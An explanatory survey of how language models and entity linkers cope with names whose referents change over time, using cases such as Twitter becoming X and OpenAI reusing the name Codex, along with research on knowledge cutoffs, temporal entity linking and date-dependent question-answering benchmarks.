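# How language models handle names that come to mean something else

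## What it means for a name to change hands

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask the assistants about products, companies, provinces and programming functions by name. But companies rebrand their products, governments redraw and rename districts, and people sometimes give an old name to something new. The training text comes from before and after such changes, so it may contain two names for the same thing or a single name that refers to two things.

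Naming can be treated as a function of a name and a time, where ref(n, t) is the thing that the name n picks out at time t, called the name's *referent*. "Name" here means a *surface form*, a particular string of characters, so "NYT" and "The New York Times" are two names with one referent. A string can also have many referents at the same moment, as "John Smith" does, and then readers have to tell from the context which one the speaker means. When a name's referent changes over time, the context often contains nothing that shows which one is meant.

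### Three kinds of change

In July 2023 the social network Twitter became X, and the service continued under the new name. This is *renaming*: ref("Twitter", 2022) = ref("X", 2024).

OpenAI's "Codex" is instead a case of *reassignment*, in which a name stays the same but comes to refer to something else, so ref("Codex", 2022) ≠ ref("Codex", 2026). OpenAI (2021) announced Codex as a descendant of its GPT-3 model that turned plain English into code and powered GitHub Copilot, a coding tool OpenAI had built with GitHub. The company began retiring the Codex models in March 2023. In April 2025 it reused the name for Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. (An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.) In May it gave the name to a second product, which *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as a cloud-based software engineering agent.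 The cloud agent ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 model.

It is more sensible to treat the Codex model and the Codex agent as two things than as one product with a long gap between versions, because most of what one could say about Codex changed at once, after the model had already gone. The model was built on GPT-3, and the agent, at launch, on o3. The model could take in about 14 kilobytes of Python code at once in 2021; in 2025 OpenAI tested codex-1 with up to 192,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The release dates also differ. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data from OpenAI, gives April 2025, which is right for the agent but nearly four years too late for the model. The trade press partly treated the two as one product; *The Return of Codex AI* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2025) reported that the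 Codex model was "back, in a new form".

An ordinary *changed fact* doesn't change what a name refers to. Satya Nadella succeeded Steve Ballmer as chief executive of Microsoft in 2014, and "Microsoft" referred to the same company before and after. Someone who missed the news is wrong about who runs Microsoft but still has the right company in mind. The phrase "Microsoft's chief executive" did come to refer to a different person, but it describes a post, and anyone who understands it knows that the holder may change. Nothing in the name "Codex" indicates that it may come to refer to something else.

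| Kind of change | In the notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | ref(n₁, t₁) = ref(n₂, t₂), with n₁ ≠ n₂ | Twitter, then X |
| Reassignment | ref(n, t₁) ≠ ref(n, t₂) | Codex the model, then Codex the agent |
| Changed fact | ref(n, t₁) = ref(n, t₂) = x, but f(x, t₁) ≠ f(x, t₂) for some attribute f | Microsoft's chief executive |

A name can be reassigned in several ways. One is plain reuse, as when the owner of Codex gave that name to something new. A merger reassigns a name less noticeably when the merged body keeps one partner's name, as Da Nang did when it absorbed the neighbouring province of Quang Nam in Vietnam's 2025 reform. The new Da Nang includes the old one, so old addresses in Da Nang are still in Da Nang, but its old area and population figures are wrong. A function in a programming library can also keep its name through a redesign that changes what it does.

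A name can also return after being dropped. Codex is also an example of this, since the name went unused for two years before it returned on another product. Sometimes the name goes back to its old bearer. The streaming service HBO Max became Max in 2023 and HBO Max again in 2025. That is two renamings and no reassignment, but it shows why a model can't simply store "HBO Max is now called Max" as a permanent correction, since that was true for about two years.

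The line between a product growing and its name changing meaning is not sharp. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* that Codex was "no longer just a coding tool" and that knowledge workers made up about a fifth of its more than five million weekly users. Codex did not turn from a coding agent into a general work tool on any single day, and most people would call this growth. But if such growth continues long enough, an old description can become as wrong as it would if the name had been reassigned outright, with no announcement to date the change.

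### Madagascar

The name Codex changed hands because a company decided it should, but names can also change hands without anyone deciding. The classic statement of this is *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), by the philosopher Gareth Evans.

Evans was disputing the causal theory, which had grown out of work by Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan a few years earlier. According to this theory, somebody first attaches a name to a thing, which philosophers call a baptism. Other people pick the name up, intending to use it for the same thing, and pass it on. A use of the name today refers to whatever is at the start of that chain. The theory explains well how people can talk about someone they know almost nothing about or are mostly wrong about.

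Evans used the name "Madagascar" as a counterexample to the causal theory. Michaelson (2022) gives the simplest version of the case in *The Vagaries of Reference*. The name, or an earlier version of it, originally referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors, misunderstood them, and passed it on as the name of an island. Polo meant to use the word as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, so by the causal theory "Madagascar" should still name part of the mainland, but it plainly names the island.

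The real history is more complicated. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, and Michaelson adds that the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, who came upon the island around 1500, first called it Saint Lawrence. These details don't solve the problem for the unamended theory, which has trouble with any case of the same kind.

Evans's own repair was to move the causal link. *Evans*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, explains that the link now runs between a thing and the body of information speakers associate with the name, and that the name denotes the dominant source of that information. Evans illustrated this with a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves a town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the elders wrongly take him for Turnip. Younger people learn the name from the elders before the elders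 die. If the elders passed on little about the original Turnip, nearly everything the survivors associate with the name comes from the hermit, and it has become his name. If they passed on a great deal, the name may still belong to the man who left, and the survivors would admit their mistake on learning the facts.

Michaelson defends the causal theory another way, by allowing baptisms that nobody intends. Whether an utterance was a slip or the start of a new practice can depend on what happens afterwards, much as Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on *Heebie Jeebies* count as the first scat singing only because others took up the style. If that is right, someone reading texts written while a name's use is shifting may be unable to tell from them whether the name will end up referring to something new.

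Deliberate reuse is no problem for the causal theory. Kripke remarked that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not carrying on the emperor's name. The owner has started a new chain. By the same reasoning, the Codex of 2025 has a second name with the same spelling as the first. The spelling alone doesn't show which chain a given use belongs to, so a language model has to work that out from the surrounding words.

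Evans's account comes closer to a model's situation. A model's response to "Codex" depends heavily on which thing most of the relevant training text is about. The comparison is limited because Evans was describing what a name denotes in a community of speakers, and a community can start using a name for something else while a model's training text stays the same. The model may then follow the dominant source of its information and still be wrong about what people now mean.

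### How a model comes by its names

During training, a model reads text and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After training on enough sentences about Codex and GitHub Copilot, the model is likely to continue "Codex is the model that powers" with "GitHub Copilot". A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from its weights alone, as opposed to what it can read in documents or search results supplied with the question.

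Training adjusts the same weights for a sentence from 2021 as for one from 2025, and it keeps no dated record of what each name meant. Many sentences also contain no clue to when they were written.

Training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the *knowledge cutoff*. Developers usually announce this date, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMLagBench* that the announced date can mislead. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to generate about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles of 2021 to 2025. After checking these by hand, they kept the 1,713 whose answers were hard to guess before the event, roughly seven for each week. They had each tested model answer them all, used DeepSeek-V3 to grade each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and applied a statistical method to look for dates at which the scores dropped.

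For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, in line with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, although the model's answer when asked was November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023, and a self-reported cutoff of September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, averaging 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that separate phases of training may explain the middle step. Whatever the cause, a cutoff can be gradual. This is a problem for a name that changed hands during that gradual decline, because the new meaning appears in the training data far less often than the old one.

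When a thing is renamed or a name is reassigned, there is usually more text from before the change than after it. Twitter had used its name for about 17 years when it became X. Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets (2024), in *Twitter should now be referred to as X*, searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, and found 54,107 documents from 2006 to early 2024 that mention Twitter in the title, abstract or keywords. Writers also did not switch immediately. Papers from late 2023 use "Twitter/X", "Twitter (now X)" and "X (formerly Twitter)", and one team deliberately kept the old name because it had collected its data in 2022. Teixeira da Silva and Nazarovets wanted authors to write only "X" from 2024 on, except in historical work. That would still leave all the older papers in circulation unchanged.

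Old web pages also stay online, where the programs that gather training text will collect them again. OpenAI's 2021 announcement still has the sentence about Codex powering GitHub Copilot, below a note from May 2025 introducing the new agent. A page by OpenAI (2022) opens with the same note and then describes the 70 applications that "Codex is now powering". A copy made this year would have a recent collection date but four-year-old content. Pęzik and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that outdated pages in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, help make a model's knowledge older than its official cutoff.

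Publishers can easily do better than this. After OpenAI dropped the name "ChatGPT API", it added a line to an older announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, explaining that "ChatGPT API" there refers to the GPT-3.5 Turbo API. That line gives the reader a value of ref(n, t). One similar sentence would be enough for the 2022 Codex page.

The imbalance can reverse. The 2021 Codex was a developer tool that was in use for less than two years, while Johnston and colleagues found that the agent's weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. A model trained on text through the end of 2026 may well have seen more about the agent than about the 2021 model. In that case, someone who is reading a 2022 paper and asks what Codex was will be poorly served.

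### Why a reused name is harder to notice

Suppose a model's training text ends before a renaming, and a user asks about the thing under its new name. If the name is newly coined, such as Entra ID, which Microsoft gave to its Azure Active Directory service in 2023, the model has little or no information about it. It may respond that it doesn't recognize the name, or run a search. Results from Pęzik and colleagues give some idea of how often models decline questions that go beyond what they have learned. After the last measured drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of the questions and Grok-4 declined 77 percent. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent, even though the instructions invited every model to write "I don't know". An unfamiliar name can therefore lead a model to indicate that it lacks information, but not reliably.

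A reused name does not alert a model that its knowledge is out of date. If a model whose training text ends in 2024 is asked what Codex builds on and how to get access, it can answer from its weights that Codex is a descendant of GPT-3, available through OpenAI's API. The answer would be fluent and consistent, and each part of it was true in 2021, before the name was reused. A search tool would correct the answer if the model used it, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search can fail to recognise a question as time-sensitive when it does not mention time, as in "What is Codex?"

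Changed facts can go unnoticed in the same way. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It answered from outdated American standards without expressing doubt, and left out a stricter European limit from February 2024. A reassigned name causes more errors at once, because nearly every detail the model remembers belongs to what the name used to mean. If the model gives an outdated answer about Microsoft's chief executive, the rest of what it can recall about Microsoft is still correct.

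The consequences also differ. An assistant that writes "Twitter" in 2026 is out of date, but the reader still knows which service it means. If it describes the 2021 Codex to somebody who has just installed the agent, that person gets information about the wrong product. They may not notice, because both products come from the same company and do similar work, so the wrong description sounds roughly right.

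Real cases do not always fit neatly into either renaming or reuse. Twitter was renamed "X", but that string was already widely used as a letter, an unknown quantity and a mark on a ballot paper. The renaming therefore posed much of the same difficulty as a reused name for a model that has only the string to work from.

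## Matching names to entries as both change, 2012 to 2024

Historians and librarians dealt with changed names long before language models existed. In 1961 the Soviet city of Stalingrad became Volgograd, so a search for "Volgograd" in a newspaper archive will miss the reports of 1942. *Named Entity Evolution Recognition on the Blogosphere* (Holzmann, Tahmasebi and Risse, 2017) uses this example to introduce *named entity evolution recognition*, the task of finding such changes automatically. (A named entity is a person, place, organisation or other thing with a proper name.) The task covers only renaming, so a system is given one name for a thing and has to find the others it has had.

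### Finding old names in an archive

Nina Tahmasebi and colleagues published the original method in 2012. As *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) explains, names usually change within a short time and because of an event, such as a marriage, a company merger or the election of a pope. News reports from that time are therefore likely to contain both the old name and the new one, and the method relies on this.

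The program starts from a name and looks for a burst, when the name occurs far more often than usual. It treats the year around the burst as the *change period*. It extracts all the names from that year's documents and links those that occur close together in a graph. Then it merges names that share words. "Cardinal Ratzinger" joins "Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger" because the longer name contains every word of the shorter one. "Pope John Paul" and "John Paul II" overlap, so the program combines them into "Pope John Paul II". Names that share no words with the group but often appear near it, as "Pope Benedict XVI" does near "Joseph Ratzinger", remain as candidates, and these are the names an archive user most needs. After filtering, the program is left with a set of *temporal co-references*, which are names that people used for the same thing, either at the same time or at different times.

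Appearing together is weak evidence that two names refer to the same thing, since "Vatican" also appears beside "Pope Benedict". Holzmann and colleagues report that, on the archive of *The New York Times*, the unfiltered method found 89 percent of the names it should have found (its recall), but only 13 percent of the names it returned were correct (its precision). A filter based on how many documents contained each name raised precision to 50 percent and cut recall to 81 percent. A filter trained on hand-labelled examples raised precision above 90 percent and kept recall above 80 percent.

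On blogs, the same method had precision below 2 percent for some names and ran out of memory for others. Holzmann and colleagues adapted it by checking candidates against DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, so the program could reject "Vatican" as a place when it was looking for a person. With this check, precision was 70 percent and recall 67 percent on a collection of leading blogs. On a more mixed collection, precision was 67 percent and recall 36 percent. The researchers supplied the correct change periods by hand, so these figures don't measure how well the burst step works. The program wrongly kept China as another name for Burma because the database described both as the same type of thing. It also wrongly dropped "Diddy" as a name for the musician Sean Combs because the closest entry was his band, Diddy – Dirty Money.

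None of this would be necessary if the changes were already recorded in one place. Holzmann and Risse (2017), in *Insights into Entity Name Evolution on Wikipedia*, checked how far Wikipedia does this. They collected 2,852 name changes from its lists of renamed places as of February 2014. For 918 of these, they had both a date and an article to search. In 572 of the 918 (62.3 percent), the article text contained the old name, the new name and the year. The share was higher for a small list of renamed products and companies, at 36 of 45. The two names and the year were often close together, and in 226 of the 572 cases a single sentence contained all three, like the one on Nyasaland becoming Malawi in 1964. Such a sentence gives the values of ref(n, t) that a reader needs.

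Holzmann and Risse estimated that short passages of this kind would cover at least 41.7 percent of all name changes. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that articles describe the changes without a listed date, about two thirds of the total, as well as they describe the dated ones. The passages they found in which the three pieces lay less than three sentences apart covered 389 of the 2,852 changes, or about 14 percent.

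### Entity linking and the prior

Entity linking matches each name in a text to the entry it refers to in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. A linker first finds the *mention*, for instance the word "Amazon" in a news story. It then lists candidate entries, such as the company, the rainforest and the warriors of Greek myth, and ranks them using the surrounding words. If "cloud computing" appears nearby, the company should rank first.

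Most linkers also use a *prior*, the share of a name's past links that go to a given entry:

P(e | m) = (links with the text m that go to entry e) / (all links with the text m)

The counts come from Wikipedia, whose editors link names to articles by hand. *On the Temporality of Priors in Entity Linking* (João, 2021) found that in the 2016 edition, 86.15 percent of the links on "Obama" went to the president, 6.47 percent to a Japanese city and 1.79 percent to a genus of flatworms, so always guessing the president would usually be right.

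A linker that relies on link counts can make many errors if people start using a name differently and the counts stay the same. Suppose 900 of a name's 1,000 links go to the old thing and 100 to the new one, giving the old thing a prior of 0.9. If 80 percent of the people who use the name today mean the new thing, a linker that uses only the prior will pick the old thing every time and be wrong in 80 percent of cases.

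The surrounding words can correct this, but only if they are decisive enough. In terms of odds,

P(new | m, words) / P(old | m, words) = [P(new | m) / P(old | m)] × [P(words | new) / P(words | old)]

With the old counts, the first factor on the right is 1/9, so the linker chooses the new thing only if the surrounding words are more than nine times as likely in a text about it as in a text about the old one. With today's usage the factor would be 4, and the linker would choose the new thing unless the words were more than four times as likely in a text about the old one. The surrounding words make it easy to tell a river from a shop, but much harder to tell apart two coding products from the same company, like the two that OpenAI called Codex.

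The counts are also slow to reflect a change in usage. If new links follow today's usage, 80 to 20, it would take about 1,333 more links for the two meanings to have equal counts, which is more than the name has received in its whole history. Counting only recent links would reflect the change sooner, but it would leave less data and cause errors on older texts.

### Priors from different years

João computed priors from six editions of Wikipedia, dated 2006 to 2016. In 2006 most links on "Amazon" went to the river, and in 2016 most went to the company. The name referred to both throughout, and only the share of links going to each changed. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of search methods, however, uses Amazon as an example of a name whose meaning has drifted, so that a search returns documents that were once accurate but are now irrelevant.

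Among 31,123 names that were common in both the 2006 and the 2016 edition, 9.44 percent had a different leading entry in 2016. Excluding names with only one possible entry, the figure was 15.36 percent. Some of these changes may only be new page titles. In 2006, the leading entry for "Hillary Clinton" was a page called "Hillary Rodham Clinton", which is the same person. João points this out but doesn't count such cases separately, so real shifts may be rarer than these percentages. "Watson" is closer to a reused name. Its leading entry was Sherlock Holmes's companion in 2006 and IBM's Watson computer in 2016, though the computer had only 6.8 percent of the links.

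João then linked names in five standard test collections by the prior alone. On one of them, news texts from 2000, accuracy was 77.19 percent with the 2006 edition, 82.63 with the 2010 edition and 79.49 with the 2016 edition. This collection has only 257 names, so the largest difference is about 14 names. On news from 1996, the 2014 edition did better than the 2006 edition, 68.16 percent against 61.86, although it was further from the texts in date. A fuller Wikipedia probably helped more than a closer date. On web pages from 2008, however, the 2006 edition did better than the 2014 edition. João did not claim a trend, and the results don't show one. The experiment shows that the choice of edition can change accuracy by several points, but all the texts date from 2008 or earlier, so it can't show how much accuracy suffers when old counts are used on newer texts.

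### TempEL

Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) built a dataset for that purpose, *TempEL*, from ten snapshots of English Wikipedia, one for each 1 January from 2013 to 2022. The test set for each year has links to 10,000 *continual* entities, which have an entry in every snapshot, and to 373 *new* ones, which first appear in that year's snapshot. They left out every mention whose correct entry was the one most often linked from that name, so a linker that always picks the most-linked entry would get everything wrong.

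Zaporojets and colleagues trained a separate linker on each year's links and tested each linker on the links from every year. Each linker was the candidate-listing part of BLINK, an existing system that uses BERT, a small language model from 2018. One copy of BERT turns the mention and its surrounding words into a vector (a list of numbers), y_m. Another turns an entry's title and description into a vector, y_e. The entry's score is the dot product y_m · y_e, and the linker returns the 64 entries with the highest scores. The researchers counted a success whenever the correct entry was among the 64, so their measure covers only the listing of candidates, not the final choice among them.

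The average score across the trained models fell by up to 3.1 percentage points for continual entities between the 2013 and 2022 tests. For new entities, it fell by up to 17.9 points and was lowest in 2021.

For continual entities, the model's age explains little of these drops. The model trained on 2022 links also did better on the 2013 test (79.0 percent) than on the 2022 test (76.0). The model trained on 2013 links scored 75.0 on the 2022 test, only one point less than the newer model. Zaporojets and colleagues suggest that the later tests are harder because Wikipedia keeps growing, so the linker has to choose among more entries that resemble one another.

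Training year mattered more for new entities. On the 2021 test, the model trained on 2013 links scored 68.8 percent, and the model trained on 2021 links scored 76.1 percent. COVID-19 accounts for most of that year's low scores, because entries related to it received 30 percent of the mentions of new entities and BERT was trained on text written before the pandemic. Most new entries are less novel than those about COVID-19. In a sample of 100, about 68 were editions of recurring events, such as the 2018 BNP Paribas Open, and about 22 had split off from existing pages.

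### Adding relations between entries

If entries become harder to tell apart, more information about each entry should help. *TIGER* (Zhang, Cao and Groth, 2024) adds the relations between entries. "Wildcats" may refer to an Arizona football team or to a film, and the two are related to very different entries in Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database of facts. TIGER extends BLINK's linker with two graphs, one joining entries that have a relation in Wikidata and one joining entries with similar descriptions. During training, a neural network combines each entry's features with those of its neighbours in the graphs. Extra terms in the training objective make the network learn what the two graphs have in common and what is particular to each. When TIGER later links a name, it uses only text.

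*CYCLE* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used the changes in those relations. In its example, Amazon's entry had "bookstore" as a neighbour in 2019, but by 2022 had lost it and gained "cloud computing". CYCLE's training uses contrastive learning to move an entry's vector towards neighbours it has gained and away from those it has lost. This helped most with entries that have few relations, where a single changed neighbour makes more difference.

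Both teams compared their systems with SpEL, a leading linker from 2023, on the TempEL snapshots from 2019 to 2022. They reported relative gains averaged over seven measures, which range from whether the correct entry came first to whether it was in the top 64. For continual entities, TIGER's gain was 16.24 percent when the test came one year after the training data and 20.93 percent when it came three years after. CYCLE's gains were 16.29 and 19.33 percent, so the two systems are about equally good. CYCLE's average gains across continual and new entities were 13.90 and 17.79 percent, but these are not directly comparable with TIGER's, which cover continual entities only.

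The share of mentions of continual entities for which the correct entry came first gives a clearer picture:

| Linker | Same year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 17.7% | 18.1% | 18.2% | 17.7% |
| SpEL | 22.9% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| TIGER | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| CYCLE | 28.6% | 28.9% | 29.7% | 30.1% |

The older linkers hardly decayed over these three years, although the TIGER and CYCLE teams both describe their systems as preventing decay. Both systems were better from the start. On the seven-measure average, TIGER led SpEL by 16.88 percent with no time gap, so only the increase from there to 20.93 percent could count as resistance to decay.

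### Three months on Twitter

Models can become less accurate at matching names faster on social media. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media*, gave models a tweet, a name in it and a definition, and asked whether the definition fitted. For instance, a definition of "Detroit" as an art museum does not fit a tweet about concerts. The training tweets came from February 2020 to August 2021, and the test tweets came from the next three months. They also trained the same models on the same number of tweets, including some from the test months. Models trained without those recent tweets were 1.7 points less accurate on average. There was no such drop when the models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, which depends little on names.

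Including unlabelled text from the test months in pre-training (the general training on text before a model learns a task) didn't help. Models pre-trained on text from those months gained 2.1 percent from recent labelled examples, about the same as the 1.9 percent gained by models whose pre-training ended earlier. This suggests that newer text alone may not teach a model which meaning to choose. These were small models, with at most 354 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to current assistants.

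### Few names that moved

These datasets contain very little reassignment. When Zaporojets and colleagues compared 100 continual entities in TempEL between 2013 and 2022, the descriptions had usually changed, but in about 95 percent of cases the meaning was the same. In CYCLE's example, Amazon moves from books to cloud computing but is still the same company. A linker can do well on such cases without learning that a familiar name now refers to something else.

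TempEL includes some new things with old names, such as "Johnson & Johnson" in a text about the company's COVID-19 vaccine. But the company kept its name too, and the dataset doesn't separate such cases from the many new sports tournaments. The drops of 3.1 and 17.9 points are therefore not estimates of what happens when a product name comes to mean something else. The closest earlier dataset that Zaporojets and colleagues found was diaNED, from 2018, which collects mentions that a reader can resolve only with information about time. Archive research covers the reverse case, new names for old things.

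### Language models as linkers

More recent linkers use a large language model to help choose the entry. ChatEL uses a model to write extra background about the mention and then pick from a list of candidates. AELC also uses a model for both steps, while LLMAEL uses one only for the background and leaves the choice to a specialised linker. *DELICATE* (Santini, Barzaghi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these systems and found that none takes into account when or where the text was written. The background therefore comes from whatever the model associates with the name, whether or not that suits the text's date.

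DELICATE, a system for historical Italian by Santini and colleagues, uses dates directly. For example, a 1978 text by the politician Aldo Moro mentions "Amendola", a surname that several Italian politicians shared, and their birth dates help to narrow the choice. The system retrieves candidates much as BLINK does, looks up the earliest date that Wikidata gives for each, and computes the interval between that date and the date of the text. A set of decision trees learns from examples how much weight to give this interval, alongside the type of entity and the similarity of the names and descriptions. Earlier systems discarded any candidate that seemed too recent, which also removed correct ones. In an optional last step, a language model with 24 billion parameters receives the date of the text and the ten best candidates with their dates, and picks one or none. Santini and colleagues report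 that DELICATE did better than the other linkers they tested, including ChatEL, on Italian texts of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Knowing the date does not always help much. Boros (2026) gave models the publication year of historical French and German newspapers for the easier task of recognising which words are names. The study tried five ways of feeding in the year, each with two ways of encoding it. Only one of the ten combinations gave a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.041), and with ten comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

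For a reused name, an entry's earliest date also helps rule out subjects that did not exist when an article was written. An article from 2022 cannot be about the Codex agent, which dates from 2025. But an article from 2026 could still be about the 2021 Codex model, because people go on writing about things after they are gone.

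## Questions whose answers depend on the date, 2021 to 2025

Dates also matter after a linker or a language model has found the right thing, because the facts about that thing may have changed.

Early tests of what language models know ignored the fact that some answers change over time. LAMA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from 2019, had models fill in blanks in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that LAMA and its successors counted an answer from any date as correct. This doesn't matter for Dante's birthplace, but a model completing "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" could name a club he left years ago and still be marked correct.

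### Facts with dates attached

An ordinary database fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United States, president, Barack Obama). A *time-stamped fact* adds a start and an end:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | president | George W. Bush | 20 January 2001 | 20 January 2009 |
| United States | president | Barack Obama | 20 January 2009 | 20 January 2017 |

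Each row gives the value of f(x, t) for one period. The question "Is George W. Bush the president?" has no answer without a date t. A *temporal cue*, a phrase such as "as of 2005", can supply the date. Without a cue, people usually mean the day they ask.

Dhingra and colleagues built a benchmark called TempLAMA from Wikidata records of this kind. They chose nine relations whose objects often change, wrote a sentence with a blank for each relation, and made a separate query for every year from 2010 to 2020 in which a fact held. This gave 50,310 queries. For Ronaldo's team, the right answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

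They also added dates to the training data. They trained T5, a language model from Google, further on news articles from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on the text alone, so it learned P(y | x), the probability of the missing words y given the surrounding text x. The other was trained with the article's year in front of each passage, in the form "year: 2014", so it learned P(y | x, t), where t is the year. The undated version tended to answer with whoever was most prominent over the whole period. For example, it named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, five years before she took office, while the dated version named David Cameron.

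Overall, the dated version scored only slightly higher on TempLAMA than the undated one, 28.2 against 26.6, on a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the correct answer. The smallest models gained nothing from the dates, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, gained 2.1 points. A publication date is also only a rough guide to when a fact held. TempLAMA has stayed in use longer than the models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) uses it to study how a year in the prompt affects what a model recalls.

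### The date of asking

People seldom include a year in their questions. For *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had annotators search existing collections for questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. In one widely used collection, about 16.5 percent of the questions were of this kind. For questions that depend on time, the annotators wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and the dates when each began and ended. Zhang and Choi could then add a date to a question and know the right answer, as in "Who went number 1 in the WNBA draft as of 2017?"

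Adding the date did not help the systems of the time. One that searched Wikipedia for its answers got 19.4 percent of these questions right without the date and 18.6 percent with it. Further training on dated questions raised its score to 23.0 percent. Zhang and Choi scored 57.0 percent on a sample they answered themselves, partly because the marking was strict about wording. When given a newer copy of Wikipedia, from 2021, the system still got only 11.5 percent of the questions whose answers had changed since 2018 right, compared with 26.6 percent of those whose answers had stayed the same.

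The same systems were even worse at recalling previous answers. The best one gave the current answer 22.5 percent of the time and the previous answer 11.3 percent. Newer models can have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on medical guidelines and found that their accuracy on past versions was 25 to 54 percent of their accuracy on current ones. So models do not always favour older information. A doctor who asks what a guideline recommended in an earlier year may get the current recommendation instead.

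*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions in four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with a false premise. One false-premise question asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. In April 2023, GPT-4 without search was generally the best model on fast-changing and recent facts, but never got more than 15 percent of them right. Adding dated search results to its prompt raised its accuracy on the whole benchmark by 49 percentage points, under a marking scheme that required every claim in the response to be correct.

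A benchmark of current facts goes out of date too, and by October 2024 the maintainers of the FreshLLMs page were updating it weekly. But updating the answers does not fix outdated wording in the questions. Vu and colleagues give "Who is the CEO of Twitter" as a sample question, although Twitter had become X before their paper came out. Their list of tested models also includes the original Codex, which a reader today could easily mistake for the coding agent of the same name.

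### The same facts in two formats

Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, saw two faults in earlier benchmarks. Most drew on Wikidata and so covered well-known people and organisations, which models memorise easily. Most also used the same answer key for every model, which is unfair to a model whose training ended before the latest change. Their own benchmark, evolveQA, uses dated announcements from the cloud platforms Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, and outbreak reports from the World Health Organization (WHO).

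A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did most of the construction. It identified the main subjects and topics of each document. The researchers' program then grouped passages about the same detail of the same subject, such as how much data a storage device can transfer. From each group, Claude wrote a question and extracted an answer from every relevant document. One question is how many AWS regions support Kendra, Amazon's search service for companies. Its successive answers were 4, 5 and 7.

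For each model tested, the researchers determined the correct answers using only documents published up to its knowledge cutoff. A model whose cutoff fell between the last two Kendra announcements should therefore answer 5. They also dropped any question whose answer had not changed before the cutoff. This left 717 questions for the earliest cutoff, August 2023, and 922 for the latest, August 2024. The 922 comprise 550 about AWS, 203 about Azure and 169 about the WHO reports. Four of the researchers checked a sample of 100 questions. They judged about 92 percent of the reference answers correct, and 80 percent of the questions passed all their quality tests.

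Twelve models answered each question in both open and multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice form used older answers as wrong options when there were enough of them. Another Claude model marked each open answer as current, outdated or otherwise incorrect. The researchers also wrote about 1,200 control questions on unchanged facts from the same sources.

Accuracy ranged from 53 to 76 percent on multiple choice and from 12 to 51 percent on open questions about the same facts. These are the AWS results for four of the models:

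| Model | Changed facts: open, current | Changed facts: open, outdated | Changed facts: multiple choice | Unchanged facts: open | Unchanged facts: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 27.0% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 46.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5% | 47.6% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% | 42.9% | 60.0% | 55.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.8% | 46.2% | 64.5% | 34.7% | 71.7% |

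All four gave the outdated answer more often than the current one. GPT-5-mini did best of the twelve models on open AWS questions, but its answers were still outdated 43 percent of the time.

### Recall or absence

Nakshatri and colleagues argue that models often give outdated answers even when they have learned the newer ones. They looked at questions where a model's open answer was outdated and checked what the same model chose from the options. They report that, on average, models gave an outdated answer but chose the current option in 32 percent of cases for the WHO reports, 41 percent for Azure and 45 percent for AWS. A model that had not learned of the change would not be expected to favor the current answer when shown both. They conclude that in these cases the newer fact is in the model's weights but the open question does not bring it out.

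The size of the gap between the two formats is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiple choice is easier for unchanged facts too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 36 points from the options on both changed and unchanged AWS facts. The changed facts differ from the unchanged ones in their high rate of outdated answers.

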